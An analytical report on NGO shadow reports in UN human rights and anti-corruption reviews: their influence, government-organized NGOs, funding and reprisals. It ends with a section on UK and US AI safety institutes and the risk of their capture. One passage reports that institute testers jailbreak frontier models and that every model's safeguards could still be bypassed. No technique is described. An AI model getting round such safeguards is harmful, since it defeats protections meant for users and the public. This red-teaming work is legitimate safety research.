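Belmark's official could recommend prompt court hearings without reading the lawyers' sentence. She might take the idea from the compilation of UN findings, which she receives at the same time as the stakeholder summary. UN treaty bodies and states in the UPR often make the same recommendations, according to Leiden University's *When Recommendations Collide*, which draws on 22 interviews with diplomats, treaty body experts, UN staff and NGOs. If an NGO repeats a treaty body's recommendation in its submission and a state takes the same one from the compilation, their recommendations will match even if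 the state never read the submission.

Australia's experience suggests that shadow reports influence what reviewers recommend. Recommendations from Australian NGOs, particularly those of a national coalition, closely matched many that Australia received from other states. But UN sources had more influence, according to a case study that also drew on interviews with people involved in the process internationally. NGOs may have supplied some of the evidence behind those UN sources. If so, they had an indirect influence that counting matching recommendations would not reveal.

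Counts can miss other kinds of influence too. If the lawyers persuade Corvia's embassy to raise a point that the UN office left out of the summary, McMahon's method doesn't count it. Some states may also reword an NGO's request to avoid appearing to copy it.

*Unpacking the Relationship between State and NGO Recommendations in the UPR Process* (Etone and Vasilliades, 2025) found that in Kenya and Zambia, the match between NGO and state recommendations depended on how the NGOs lobbied and whether they had a well-organized national coalition. This is somewhat better evidence of influence than a match alone, because lobbying shouldn't matter if states would reach the same conclusions on their own. But a strong coalition may also be better at choosing subjects that states already care about.

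Oleschuk (2025), in *The Role of Civil Society Organisations in Realising International Human Rights*, compared the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) requests on criminal justice with the recommendations the United States received in 2010, 2015 and 2020. Her findings suggest that an NGO should show its expertise, tie each request to international human rights law and name the domestic body that ought to act. Naming that body is especially useful in a federal country, where the national government may have no power to change the law in question. The ACLU is large and famous, though, so the same approach may do less for a group that delegates don't know.

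Beckstrand found a similar pattern in a sample of 3,500 NGO requests from the first cycle. Requests from organizations with consultative status had closer matches among the states' recommendations. Matches also became closer in later sessions, perhaps because governments were learning to use the documents. Whether an NGO was based in the country under review made no clear difference. This fits poorly with the argument that reviewers value local knowledge, although local groups often supply the facts in reports that international organizations send.

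NGOs probably do influence some recommendations. Delegates have little time to do their own research, and NGOs give them short, ready-to-use texts. But none of these studies can show whether NGOs account for most of the 27 close matches or only a few.

### Are NGO-backed recommendations easier to refuse?

Three studies have asked how governments respond to recommendations that NGOs support, and their answers differ.

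| Study | Reviews covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moss | 16 countries in 2008 | Governments accepted 38 per cent of the recommendations that matched NGO concerns and 57 per cent of the others |
| McMahon | December 2008 to May 2012 | Governments accepted 80 per cent of the recommendations that matched NGO requests and 74 per cent of all recommendations |
| Beckstrand | 21,344 recommendations from the first cycle | The odds of rejection rose by 0.3 per cent with each additional NGO report on the country |

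Terman and Voeten found that governments are more likely to refuse demanding recommendations, so Moss's figures don't necessarily show that NGO support makes a recommendation less welcome.

Suppose that four fifths of the recommendations that match NGO concerns are demanding and the rest are mild, and that the proportions are reversed for all other recommendations. At Terman and Voeten's acceptance rates, 56 per cent for demanding recommendations and 96 per cent for mild ones, governments would accept 64 per cent of the first group and 88 per cent of the second. That 24-point gap would be larger than the 19 points Moss found, even though no government had rejected a recommendation because an NGO supported it. An NGO could close the gap by asking for less, but that would not be much of a success.

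McMahon's data fit this explanation. In his sample, the recommendations that matched NGO requests called for about as much action as state recommendations in general, and governments accepted them slightly more often. His sample is much larger than Moss's, and he left out the first two sessions because states were still learning how the review worked.

However, his 80 per cent probably overstates the NGOs' success. His percentages add up to 106, apparently because one NGO request could count as both accepted and rejected when several states made similar recommendations. More than half of the matches were general, and a government has little reason to refuse a vague request. He doesn't report how often governments accepted the close matches, which would be more informative for NGOs.

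Whether governments accept a recommendation depends heavily on its subject. They accepted 94 per cent of the recommendations that matched NGO requests on disability but only 66 per cent of those on freedom of expression, perhaps because a free press threatens them more than wheelchair access does. Close matches were less common on both subjects (17 and 25 per cent of NGO requests, respectively) than overall (27 per cent).

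Beckstrand found that governments rejected more recommendations when more NGOs had reported on their country, even after controlling for how much each recommendation demanded, its subject, the region and the country's human rights record. The effect is small. If a government would normally reject 25 per cent of the recommendations it receives, 50 additional NGO reports would be associated with a rejection rate of about 28 per cent. One step up on his scale of how much a recommendation demands would raise the rate from 25 to about 36 per cent.

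He interprets this as governments resisting when many NGOs criticise them at once. That may sometimes happen, but NGOs also write more about countries where a dispute is already under way, and those governments would probably reject more recommendations anyway. A general index of human rights won't capture every such dispute.

States that take up NGO requests on sensitive subjects can expect governments to reject more of their recommendations. In Beckstrand's sample, NGO requests on basic freedoms were more likely than others to be matched by a state's recommendation, but governments were also more likely to reject them. Requests on economic, social and cultural rights showed the opposite pattern. A low acceptance rate can therefore be a sign that reviewers raised difficult subjects, as shadow reports are meant to encourage.

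### The anti-corruption review leaves fewer traces

No comparable count appears to exist for the anti-corruption review. A researcher could compare how a country's parallel report and the official executive summary cover the same subjects. The invented case of Arland shows how this might look and why the comparison would be hard to interpret.

| Subject | Parallel report by the local group | Official executive summary |
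|---|---|---|
| Asset declarations | 40 of 120 senior officials filed nothing last year | The law requires yearly declarations; Arland should consider better checks |
| Ethics office | Two staff and no power to impose fines | Arland should consider giving the office more resources |
| Access to information | A ministry refused three requests without giving reasons | No criticism |

Both documents identify a weakness in asset declarations, but the official report leaves out the count. Perhaps the reviewers never saw the figure, or Arland persuaded them to drop it. Both also describe the ethics office as too weak, but the reviewers could have learned this from the office's staff. The official report omits access to information, which is even harder to explain. The reviewers may have ignored the local group's complaint, looked into it and found it wrong, or included it in a draft that Arland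 objected to.

The government has a say in the summary's wording, so overlap between the two documents is weaker evidence that the shadow report had influence than a match in the UPR would be. A difference between them is also weaker evidence that it had none.

Interviews with Belmark's experts might help if the confidentiality rules let them answer. The new annex on outside contributions could also show that the reviewers had the local group's material, if Arland included it there and published the full report.

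### What governments did afterwards

Lane describes two studies that estimated what share of first-cycle UPR recommendations governments carried out. UPR Info looked at 165 countries about two years after their reviews and found that governments had fully implemented 18 per cent of the recommendations and partly implemented another 30 per cent. The Universal Rights Group, a think tank in Geneva, looked at 74 countries after about four years and found that governments had fully implemented 48 per cent and partly implemented another 20 per cent.

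Governments had more time to act in the second study, but the choice of sources probably matters more. UPR Info relied mainly on NGOs, while the Universal Rights Group used governments' own reports. Lane averages the two studies' results, which gives 33 per cent fully and 25 per cent partly implemented. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle two biased sources, but the true figures may not lie halfway between them. Lane knows of no study across many countries for the second or third cycle.

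Acceptance seems to make some difference. Halfway through the first cycle, governments had at least partly implemented 55 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted and 19 per cent of those they had only noted, according to UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect*. Part of this gap must exist because governments accept recommendations they already planned to carry out. Since governments sometimes act on recommendations they refused in Geneva, the lawyers in Arland would have some reason to keep pressing for one that their government had only noted.

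These figures give a very rough estimate of the whole process. Of 100 NGO recommendations in the summary, reviewing states make matching recommendations for 67, and governments accept about 54 of those in some form. If governments act on 55 per cent of these, about 29 lead to at least a partial step within two years or so. This assumes governments treat NGO-backed recommendations like any others, which neither study tested. The estimate also counts vague matches and half-measures as successes, and it doesn't show how many of the 29 steps governments would have taken anyway.

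Beckstrand found that when NGOs were more involved between reviews, there was also more reporting on what governments had done about earlier recommendations. This reporting is useful for monitoring, but an increase in it doesn't show that governments made more reforms. A government might even look worse because more people were checking.

UPR Info also lists reforms that it calls "direct results of the UPR". In 2008, Canada recommended that South Korea make marital rape a crime. Slovakia raised the issue again in 2012, South Korea accepted both recommendations, and marital rape became a crime there in 2013. In Pakistan's first review, Egypt, Ireland and the United Kingdom asked for a national human rights institution. Pakistan passed a law to create one in June 2012, eight states raised the issue again at its second review, and the institution began work in 2015.

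The order of events in both cases is consistent with the UPR having helped. But a government often hears the same demand from courts, voters, other UN bodies and its own officials. Lane points out that UPR Info didn't prove that the UPR caused the changes, although he thinks it very possible. UPR Info acknowledges that a recommendation's exact impact is hard to isolate.

Other cases on the list are weaker. Estonia recommended in 2012 that Brazil consider freedom of expression when drafting its cybercrime law, and Brazil adopted a law on internet rights in 2014, which is a related but different kind of law. Switzerland asked Tajikistan in 2011 to protect freedom of expression, and UPR Info counts the media law that Tajikistan adopted in 2013 as an improvement. A new media law can protect journalists or restrict them, so its adoption alone is weak evidence of improvement. Tajikistan later closed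 hundreds of NGOs, which gives reason to doubt that freedom of expression improved.

Botswana shows that a government may not act on even a modest recommendation it has accepted. It received 33 recommendations on the death penalty over two cycles and accepted two, both from Uruguay. One was to hold a public debate, and local NGOs reported by 2015 that the government had taken no steps toward it.

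All these cases begin with a state's recommendation. To credit a shadow report, one would also have to show, for example, that Canada took its point on marital rape from Korean NGOs, and UPR Info doesn't try to show this. The NGO's role is better documented in the case of forced evictions in the Dominican Republic. But that case involved a treaty body rather than other governments, and the record shows that the committee changed what it asked, but not that the government changed how it treated people.

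UPR Info finds it easier to link the UPR to changes in how people work together. In Thailand, NGOs formed a coalition for the review, and in Kenya the government and outside groups worked together on an implementation plan. UPR Info also thinks the process gave activists for gay and transgender rights in Viet Nam and Sri Lanka more legitimacy. These claims rest partly on 45 interviews with people who took part, many of whom had an interest in calling the process worthwhile. The claims are still plausible, since a coalition that forms to write a UPR submission probably owes something to the UPR, but they don't show whether such coalitions then win reforms.

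### How to tell cause from coincidence

A lottery could separate the effect of lobbying from coincidence. Suppose a coalition in Arland has 40 draft recommendations in its submission but time to lobby embassies on only 20. It could choose those 20 at random. Researchers who didn't know which ones it had chosen would then check how many of the 40 had a close match among the states' recommendations. If 12 of the lobbied recommendations and 6 of the others had a match, lobbying would be a likely explanation for the difference, because the two sets should otherwise be similar.

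One country would be too few to rule out luck, but 30 would probably be enough for a difference that large. The coalition would lose little, since it had to leave out half of its recommendations anyway. It could also exempt a few that were too urgent to leave to chance.

Each state makes only two or three recommendations, so a request the coalition lobbies for may push out another it also wanted. The researchers would therefore need to check whether the total number of matches also rose.

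The same lottery could in principle show whether governments act, but the effect would be much harder to detect. Suppose lobbying makes a reviewing state 20 percentage points more likely to adopt a recommendation, and its adoption makes the government 20 points more likely to act. Lobbying would then raise the share of recommendations on which governments act by only four points, say from 30 to 34 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 2,100 recommendations in each group. With 20 per group in each country, the study would have to cover more than a hundred countries. NGOs could therefore be having a worthwhile effect that a study of ordinary size would miss.

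The anti-corruption review offers another way to test this, because governments will draw lots to decide which countries are reviewed first in the next phase. If countries reviewed early reform sooner than those still waiting, the review is probably part of the reason. To isolate the effect of parallel reports, the Coalition could also draw lots to decide which of the groups that want to write one receive its limited funding. Researchers would then compare countries on something they can count in every country, such as the share of officials who file asset declarations. They would need to collect the first figures before the reviews begin in 2027.

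## Who writes the reports, who pays, and who is punished

A shadow report can correct a lenient reviewer only if the group that writes it is independent of the government under review, can get the facts, and can publish them safely. Many groups lack at least one of these. A government can also offset criticism without silencing anyone by having its own groups submit praise.

### Praise from groups the government controls

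A government-organized NGO is a nominally independent group that a government creates or controls. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) received 162 submissions for China's UPR on 23 January 2024, according to its *Summary of stakeholders' submissions on China* (2023). Two organizations have since tried to work out how many came from groups close to the Chinese state.

The first count comes from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body. In *UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, its staff judged 80 of the 162 submissions to be "PRC-sympathetic". Of these, 41 came from mainland China, 23 from Hong Kong and Macau, and 16 from Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. The second count comes from *China's efforts to block civil society access to the United Nations*, which Viana David (2025) wrote for ISHR. He attributed 36 per cent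 of the submissions, or about 58, to groups that are or appear to be government-organized, up from 25 per cent at China's previous review in 2018.

The two counts differ partly because they measure different things. The Commission looked at content, counting submissions that left out abuses other sources had raised or that repeated the claims in China's national report. ISHR asks whether a state effectively controls the group, for example through money or administration, and whether the group consistently takes that state's side.

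The Commission also looked for signs of control. It found charters for 27 of the 41 mainland organizations, and 24 of those charters required loyalty to the Communist Party. At least 15 of the 41 had a Party branch. The United Nations Association of China has a loyalty clause in its Chinese charter but left it out of the English translation.

The UN office has to fit the praise into the same ten pages as the criticism. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the summary on China came from government-organized groups, but their submissions are included. In its 2018 summary, OHCHR reported a call for "constructive dialogue and cooperation" from the Chinese Association for International Understanding, which a department of the Communist Party set up in 1981. The office's preference for reputable senders doesn't exclude such groups, since 32 of the 80 organizations on the Commission's list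 had consultative status.

Ten NGOs could speak when the Council adopted the outcome of China's review in June 2024. According to Viana David, 26 Chinese government-organized groups registered and got five of the ten places. They had got six at the previous adoption, in 2019. They also filled most of the NGO seats at the review itself. Most of the activists in Geneva who work on China queued for over an hour without getting in.

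Experienced diplomats may not believe the praise. One from the Global South told ISHR that a group claiming everything is perfect "raises flags", and a Western diplomat doubted that such praise could convince anyone. These are only two anonymous interviews, but they suggest that the praise harms independent groups more by taking up their time and space than by fooling anyone. A friendly reviewer may still find it useful. Just as Corvia's delegate needed a published source before she could criticise Arland, Dunmere's delegate could use a loyal women's association as a source for his compliments.

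Viana David also names India, Pakistan, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Iran and Israel as countries whose government-organized groups are active at the Council. A government can also use such groups before the review begins. China listed 15 NGOs it had consulted on its first national report and 22 on its second. All of them were government-organized, according to *Civil Society Participation in China's UPR* (2019), by the NGO Human Rights in China (HRIC).

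### Why lists of these groups are disputed

The Commission acknowledges that a group's praise for a government doesn't prove that the government controls it. Its list includes the Beijing Greenovation Institute for Public Welfare Development, although staff found no charter, couldn't tell whether the institute had a Party branch, and saw no prominent promotion of Party policy on its website. An association that writes only about disability will leave out torture, which the Commission's test could count as a material omission.

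A loyalty clause is stronger evidence, but the Commission thinks China increasingly requires groups to have one. The clause may therefore show what a group must accept to exist legally, rather than who wrote its submission. A group with such a clause is still hardly free to criticise the Party.

The people who compile the lists have their own interests. The Commission belongs to a rival government, and ISHR campaigns for the independent groups that compete for the same speaking places. Their counts can also differ widely. For China's 2023 review by the UN committee on economic and social rights, Viana David counts 44 government-organized submissions out of 89, while the Commission cites a count of at least 23. It seems safe to conclude that government-organized groups sent a large share of the submissions in 2024, but not to rely on an exact figure.

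An official UN list might do more harm than good. Viana David recommends judging each group separately rather than using a fixed definition, because governments could use one to exclude their critics. States can already delay groups' accreditation at the UN. A committee of 19 states examines applications for consultative status, and any member can delay one by asking a question. China asked 747 questions between 2020 and 2024, some of them about applicants' funders, and some applicants have waited more than six years. The United States and the United Kingdom have delayed Chinese applicants in the same way, by asking about their independence from the state. An official test of independence would give every committee member another basis for questions that delay applications.

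### Whom the government invites

In the anti-corruption review, a government has less need to create friendly NGOs because it can choose which existing ones meet the reviewers. According to the UNCAC Coalition, some governments invited friendly groups, and some invited only organizations that work at the national level. Many governments didn't tell the groups which officials and other NGOs would attend, or send them a draft of the self-assessment checklist. The Coalition thought some of these meetings were little more than a formality.

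Suppose Arland invites the anti-corruption group on Monday to a meeting on Thursday and keeps its checklist secret. The group can present its count of missing asset declarations, but it can't respond to the government's account, which it hasn't seen. If the head of the ethics office also attends, the group may leave out what her staff said in interviews.

Some governments have given up part of this control. Albania's focal point asked the Coalition which groups to invite, while Togo and Zimbabwe each asked one prominent organization to coordinate civil society's part in its review. The Coalition may still favour its own members, and a prominent organization may overlook its rivals, but either would find it harder than the government to justify leaving out every critic. Australia, Cambodia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea were among the countries that gave at least two weeks' notice.

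The Coalition lists 13 countries that arranged for reviewers to meet NGOs without the government. These meetings let people speak without an official listening, but a government that sent the invitations knows who came and could still punish them afterwards. The UN Secretary-General named Burundi, one of the 13, in his 2026 report on reprisals. The Coalition describes these meetings as good practice but hasn't tested whether NGOs say more in them.

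### Where the money goes

The Coalition has supported parallel reports in every region, but donors rarely pay for them in rich countries. The Coalition's count from November 2025 is below.

| Region | Published | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 0 |
| Europe | 8 | 0 |
| South-West Asia and Northern Africa | 3 | 1 |

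The 49 published reports cover at most about a quarter of the convention's parties. The only report on any part of the United States concerns Puerto Rico, which the Coalition counts under the Caribbean. Some European countries also receive aid, so even the eight reports on Europe may include few on rich countries.

This leaves a gap because stolen money often ends up in rich countries. The Coalition points out that these countries also often host people who enable corruption elsewhere. Suppose a minister in Arland takes a bribe, and a lawyer in Belmark sets up a company that buys him a flat there. A group in Arland might document the bribe, but the flat's ownership records are in Belmark. The convention's rules on recovering stolen assets apply to both countries, but if no donor will pay a group in Belmark to examine that country's property register, reviewers may read a detailed account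 of Arland's failures and nothing comparable about Belmark's.

British NGOs have shown that groups in a rich country can contribute anyway. They answered the government's checklist and presented their findings to the reviewers in a meeting, but they already had a coalition to do the work.

Money also affects how much a group can find out, because it may need to pay a lawyer as well as a researcher to get review documents. The Coalition's information campaign sent 51 requests for these documents to authorities in 46 countries. Those in 15 countries never answered, and only five countries released everything they held. In Spain, the NGO Access Info Europe won a court ruling that the checklist should be public, but the government had still not complied by November 2025.

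### Do funders set the agenda?

The regional counts suggest that donors influence which countries get a parallel report, but they don't show that donors influence the reports' content. The official review also limits donors' choice of subject, since the reports follow the chapters under review.

A donor could still affect the findings without giving instructions. If Belmark's aid agency pays the group in Arland, the group may avoid criticising Belmark's banks because it hopes for another grant. An outsider would find that hard to detect, because the evidence would be criticism left out of the report.

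If groups disclosed who funds their reports, readers would at least know where to look for gaps. The UN already asks organizations seeking consultative status to disclose their funding, including money from governments, but groups can send UPR submissions without that status.

Disclosure can also help a hostile government. In March 2020, China's diplomats held an exhibition at the Human Rights Council with a video attacking the Network of Chinese Human Rights Defenders. The presenter called the group US-backed and said it had based an estimate of detained Uyghurs on interviews with eight people. Mentioning American support was enough to suggest that an American had influenced the estimate, without his having to show it. The complaint about the interviews, if accurate, deserves an answer that explains the group's method.

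Joint authorship does little to reduce a funder's influence unless the co-authors depend on different funders. The label "joint submission" also doesn't guarantee multiple authors. The Commission names only one organization as the author for each of two joint submissions in China's 2024 review. A government commission manages one of these organizations, and the other is the Shaanxi Patriotic Volunteer Association, whose charter requires loyalty to the Party.

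### Reprisals

The UN Secretary-General reports every year on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights. His latest report covers May 2025 to April 2026 and names 32 states, according to Global Issues' *UN report warns of reprisals against those who collaborate in defence* (2026). At least 43 people and four organizations faced repression outside their own countries, including detention, physical attacks and confiscated passports. More than half of the 32 states had applied or passed laws restricting civil society.

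Eight of the 32 countries, including China, Egypt, France and India, sat on the Human Rights Council, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression* (2026). The Secretary-General left out verified claims about four more countries because publishing them could have endangered the victims.

These figures are a minimum, since many victims are afraid to report what happened. ISHR alone sent the UN 66 cases from 24 countries. The number of states named is also a poor guide to whether things are getting worse. ISHR's *HRC60* reports that it was also 32 the year before. A country where nobody dares to contact the UN may never be named.

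Kaddour Chouicha and Jamila Loukil belonged to the Algerian League for the Defence of Human Rights, which helped prepare two reports that the UN office cited in its summary for Algeria's 2022 review. On their way to the pre-session in Geneva on 24 August 2022, they missed their flight because border police at Oran airport were questioning them, according to MENA Rights Group (2025). The police reportedly asked about their "involvement with foreigners" and threatened to take Chouicha to a police station. They told Loukil she could fly, but she felt threatened and stayed. The Secretary-General included the case in his reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to MENA Rights Group's *Intimidation and reprisals for cooperation with the UN*.

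Kadar Abdi Ibrahim, a human rights defender from Djibouti, took part in his country's review in Geneva in 2018 and has faced a travel ban since then. ISHR has criticised the Secretary-General for not following up on his case.

Intimidation also happens inside the UN. At China's 2024 review, at least two Tibetan activists said that representatives of government-organized groups had photographed them in the queue. One activist had to call UN police repeatedly to get the picture deleted.

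China says it opposes reprisals, but in 2021 its representative told the Council that people who commit crimes "under the guise of human rights" must still be punished. Cooperation with the UN shouldn't protect anyone from prosecution for an ordinary crime. But the Secretary-General's latest report records the continued misuse of counter-terrorism, cybercrime and national security laws, so a charge alone doesn't show that a crime took place.

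Reprisals can also distort the evidence reviewers receive. If Arland arrested the lawyers, reviewers would receive fewer critical submissions at its next review, while its loyal associations would keep writing. A delegate who judged by the number of complaints would think Arland had improved.

### What protection exists

The UN mostly relies on publicity and diplomacy to protect people from reprisals. An Assistant Secretary-General leads its response, and the Human Rights Council's presidents raise allegations with the ambassadors of the states concerned. United Nations (2025) records that the presidents received allegations about six states in the year to April 2025, two of which were Council members when the alleged incidents occurred. Seven treaty bodies also dealt with allegations, and four asked governments to take interim measures to protect people at risk. Governments raised reprisals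 connected with the UPR at three sessions of the Council.

The UN's fund for torture victims can give emergency grants to organizations it already supports, and one government has started a pilot programme that temporarily hosts threatened activists. But none of the UN officials involved can force Arland to return a passport.

Anonymity may protect people better in some cases. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people affected by the bank's projects, and complainants asked for confidentiality in 75 of its 152 cases. The UPR summary names its sources, so a group at risk may need a foreign partner to submit its findings. Or it could send them confidentially to a treaty body and hope that they reach the UPR through the UN's compilation. Either route hides the group from Arland but makes it harder for Belmark's official to ask how the group counted.

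According to the Global Anticorruption Blog, UN experts proposed a tracking mechanism to the anti-corruption convention's parties in 2025. It would include a safe platform for reports and coordinated responses.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for coalitions, since working together seems to help NGOs get their points into both the UPR summary and states' recommendations. But this influence doesn't show that their reports are accurate, because a coalition can repeat a mistake and a government can organize a coalition.

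Disclosure has helped outsiders identify groups that aren't independent, as the Commission's search through Chinese charters shows. It helps less when a group publishes an incomplete translation of its charter, or no charter at all. No one appears to have tested whether reviewers trust a report more when they know who paid for it.

The case for publishing methods rests mainly on reasoning. If Arland's lawyers publish their methods, a reviewer who doubts their motives can still ask the government for the registers the lawyers used. A loyal association that offers only praise gives the reviewer nothing comparable to check. The lawyers should still remove details that could identify their interviewees.

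A right of reply also seems sensible but untested. The lawyers could send their count to the interior ministry two weeks before publication and print its answer. If the ministry pointed out that some of the 300 people had seen a judge in another district, the lawyers could correct the figure before Arland used the error against them in Geneva. But the ministry might also use the two weeks to alter the registers or arrest the lawyers. If that is a real danger, they would do better to publish first and correct any mistakes afterwards.

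## What is known about AI institutes, and who already examines them

A shadow report normally responds to an official review, but no such review exists for AI institutes. Anyone writing a shadow report on an institute would have to start from what the institutes publish and what parliamentary committees, journalists and researchers have found. Most of this material concerns the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, which has had three names in three years.

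### What the two institutes do

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Its staff test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping somebody make a biological weapon. They also try to get round the safeguards that developers build into their models. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from Britain's science department (DSIT), summarizes two years of this work. Testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with a later generation of models. The safeguards of every system they tested could still be bypassed. AISI now publishes these findings regularly in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which does not make policy recommendations.

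The American body began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it must also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The center is therefore partly an advocate for the companies whose models it tests. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

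The table compares the two in late 2026. The American entries on money, leadership and publication come from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | None; the head of its parent institute is acting director |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
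| Legal position | No statutory power to demand a model | No permanent legal standing |
| Publication | Regular trends report, research and guidance | Has stopped publishing its research |

### How they get the models

In May 2026, the US center (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said in its announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with some or all safeguards removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can be classified.

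AISI works on similar terms. Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute on the same day, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

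Events in September 2026 showed how easily AISI could lose access to new models. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that only certain US organizations could use it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as one of two refusals by Anthropic within a month.

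De Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

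The threat to AISI's access came from a foreign government with its own security worries. There is no public case of a developer cutting off an institute because it disliked a finding. But a developer may decline to share a model for any reason, or without giving one, so such a case could easily stay hidden.

### Why people fear capture

A public body is captured when it serves the industry it should assess rather than the public. An institute that depends on voluntary access to developers' models has a reason to be gentle with them. If AISI embarrassed a developer in public, the developer might provide its next model too late for proper testing. AISI's managers could foresee this without being threatened. They would be in a similar position to Dunmere's delegate, who praised Arland because his country needed Arland's gas.

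Institutes also recruit from the companies they test, since few other places train people to evaluate advanced models. In April 2024, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute. He had run a research team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had also worked at OpenAI. Recruits like these know what a developer might overlook or play down, but they may also have friends at their old company and hope to return.

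Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became director of the US center in April 2026. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity for the job, then lost it after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute. Without published rules on conflicts of interest, an outsider can't tell whether the officials had a reasonable concern about such conflicts or were punishing a company they disliked.

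British MPs raised similar concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He took a global lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. The government reportedly planned to let him keep both posts, and Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business that concerned it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, saw "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict and say whether it would review its rules on such moves. The affair is weak evidence about AISI's own staff, because ARIA is a separate body, but it gives more reason to doubt the government's checks on senior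 people who join AI companies.

An institute can also be too close to its own government. According to AP, two former officials said staff at the US center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. The center could become better funded and still find it harder to publish bad news.

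In Britain, Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while remaining at AISI. The institute then hired Adam Beaumont from the intelligence agency GCHQ as its interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. These links help AISI advise ministers and test for security threats, but they also make it harder for AISI to contradict a government that presents the institute as a national success.

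The US center's official role adds to the worry, because the commerce secretary made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that this departed from the original plan to develop AI safety together with academics and civil society. She works for Data & Society, a research group, and took part in the first planning workshop in November 2023. By her account, civil society had trouble being heard even then. She asked that every working group consider its concerns, but the organizers didn't do this, and a proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security. The consortium that the institute launched in 2024 included unions and nonprofits, though, among its more than 200 members.

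This shows that capture could happen. No public evidence shows that either institute has softened a finding to please a developer, and AISI's statement that every system it tested had weaknesses counts slightly against this having happened. But outsiders usually see only the published version, so, as with the anti-corruption reviews, they can't know what a draft contained before the people it criticised read it.

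### The international network

Ten AI institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI has coordinated the network since December 2025, according to a minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

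The network met in Seoul in July 2026, during a large machine-learning conference. Industry leaders and civil society organizations also attended. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting. Members compared testing tools and discussed how to evaluate AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. They also completed their first guidance document, written for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose what to measure, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities, and what records to keep.

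NGOs had more access in Seoul than they do at UNCAC's Review Group, which doesn't admit them. But Seoul was a technical meeting, where no member of the network had to account for its conduct. Neither the network nor any other international body appears to review whether the members are independent of developers or of their own governments.

Some of its work could still help a future reviewer. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, and should hold back only details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil later tests. A reviewer could ask every institute to meet that standard. The US center would currently fail it because it has stopped publishing its reports.

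Members would probably be lenient reviewers because they work together so closely. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings and made staff exchanges possible, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Britain and the United States had announced a similar staff exchange in 2025. AISI also needs American goodwill to get access to American models. If the network asked it to judge whether the US center was independent of the White House, and it answered frankly, it could lose the access its work depends on.

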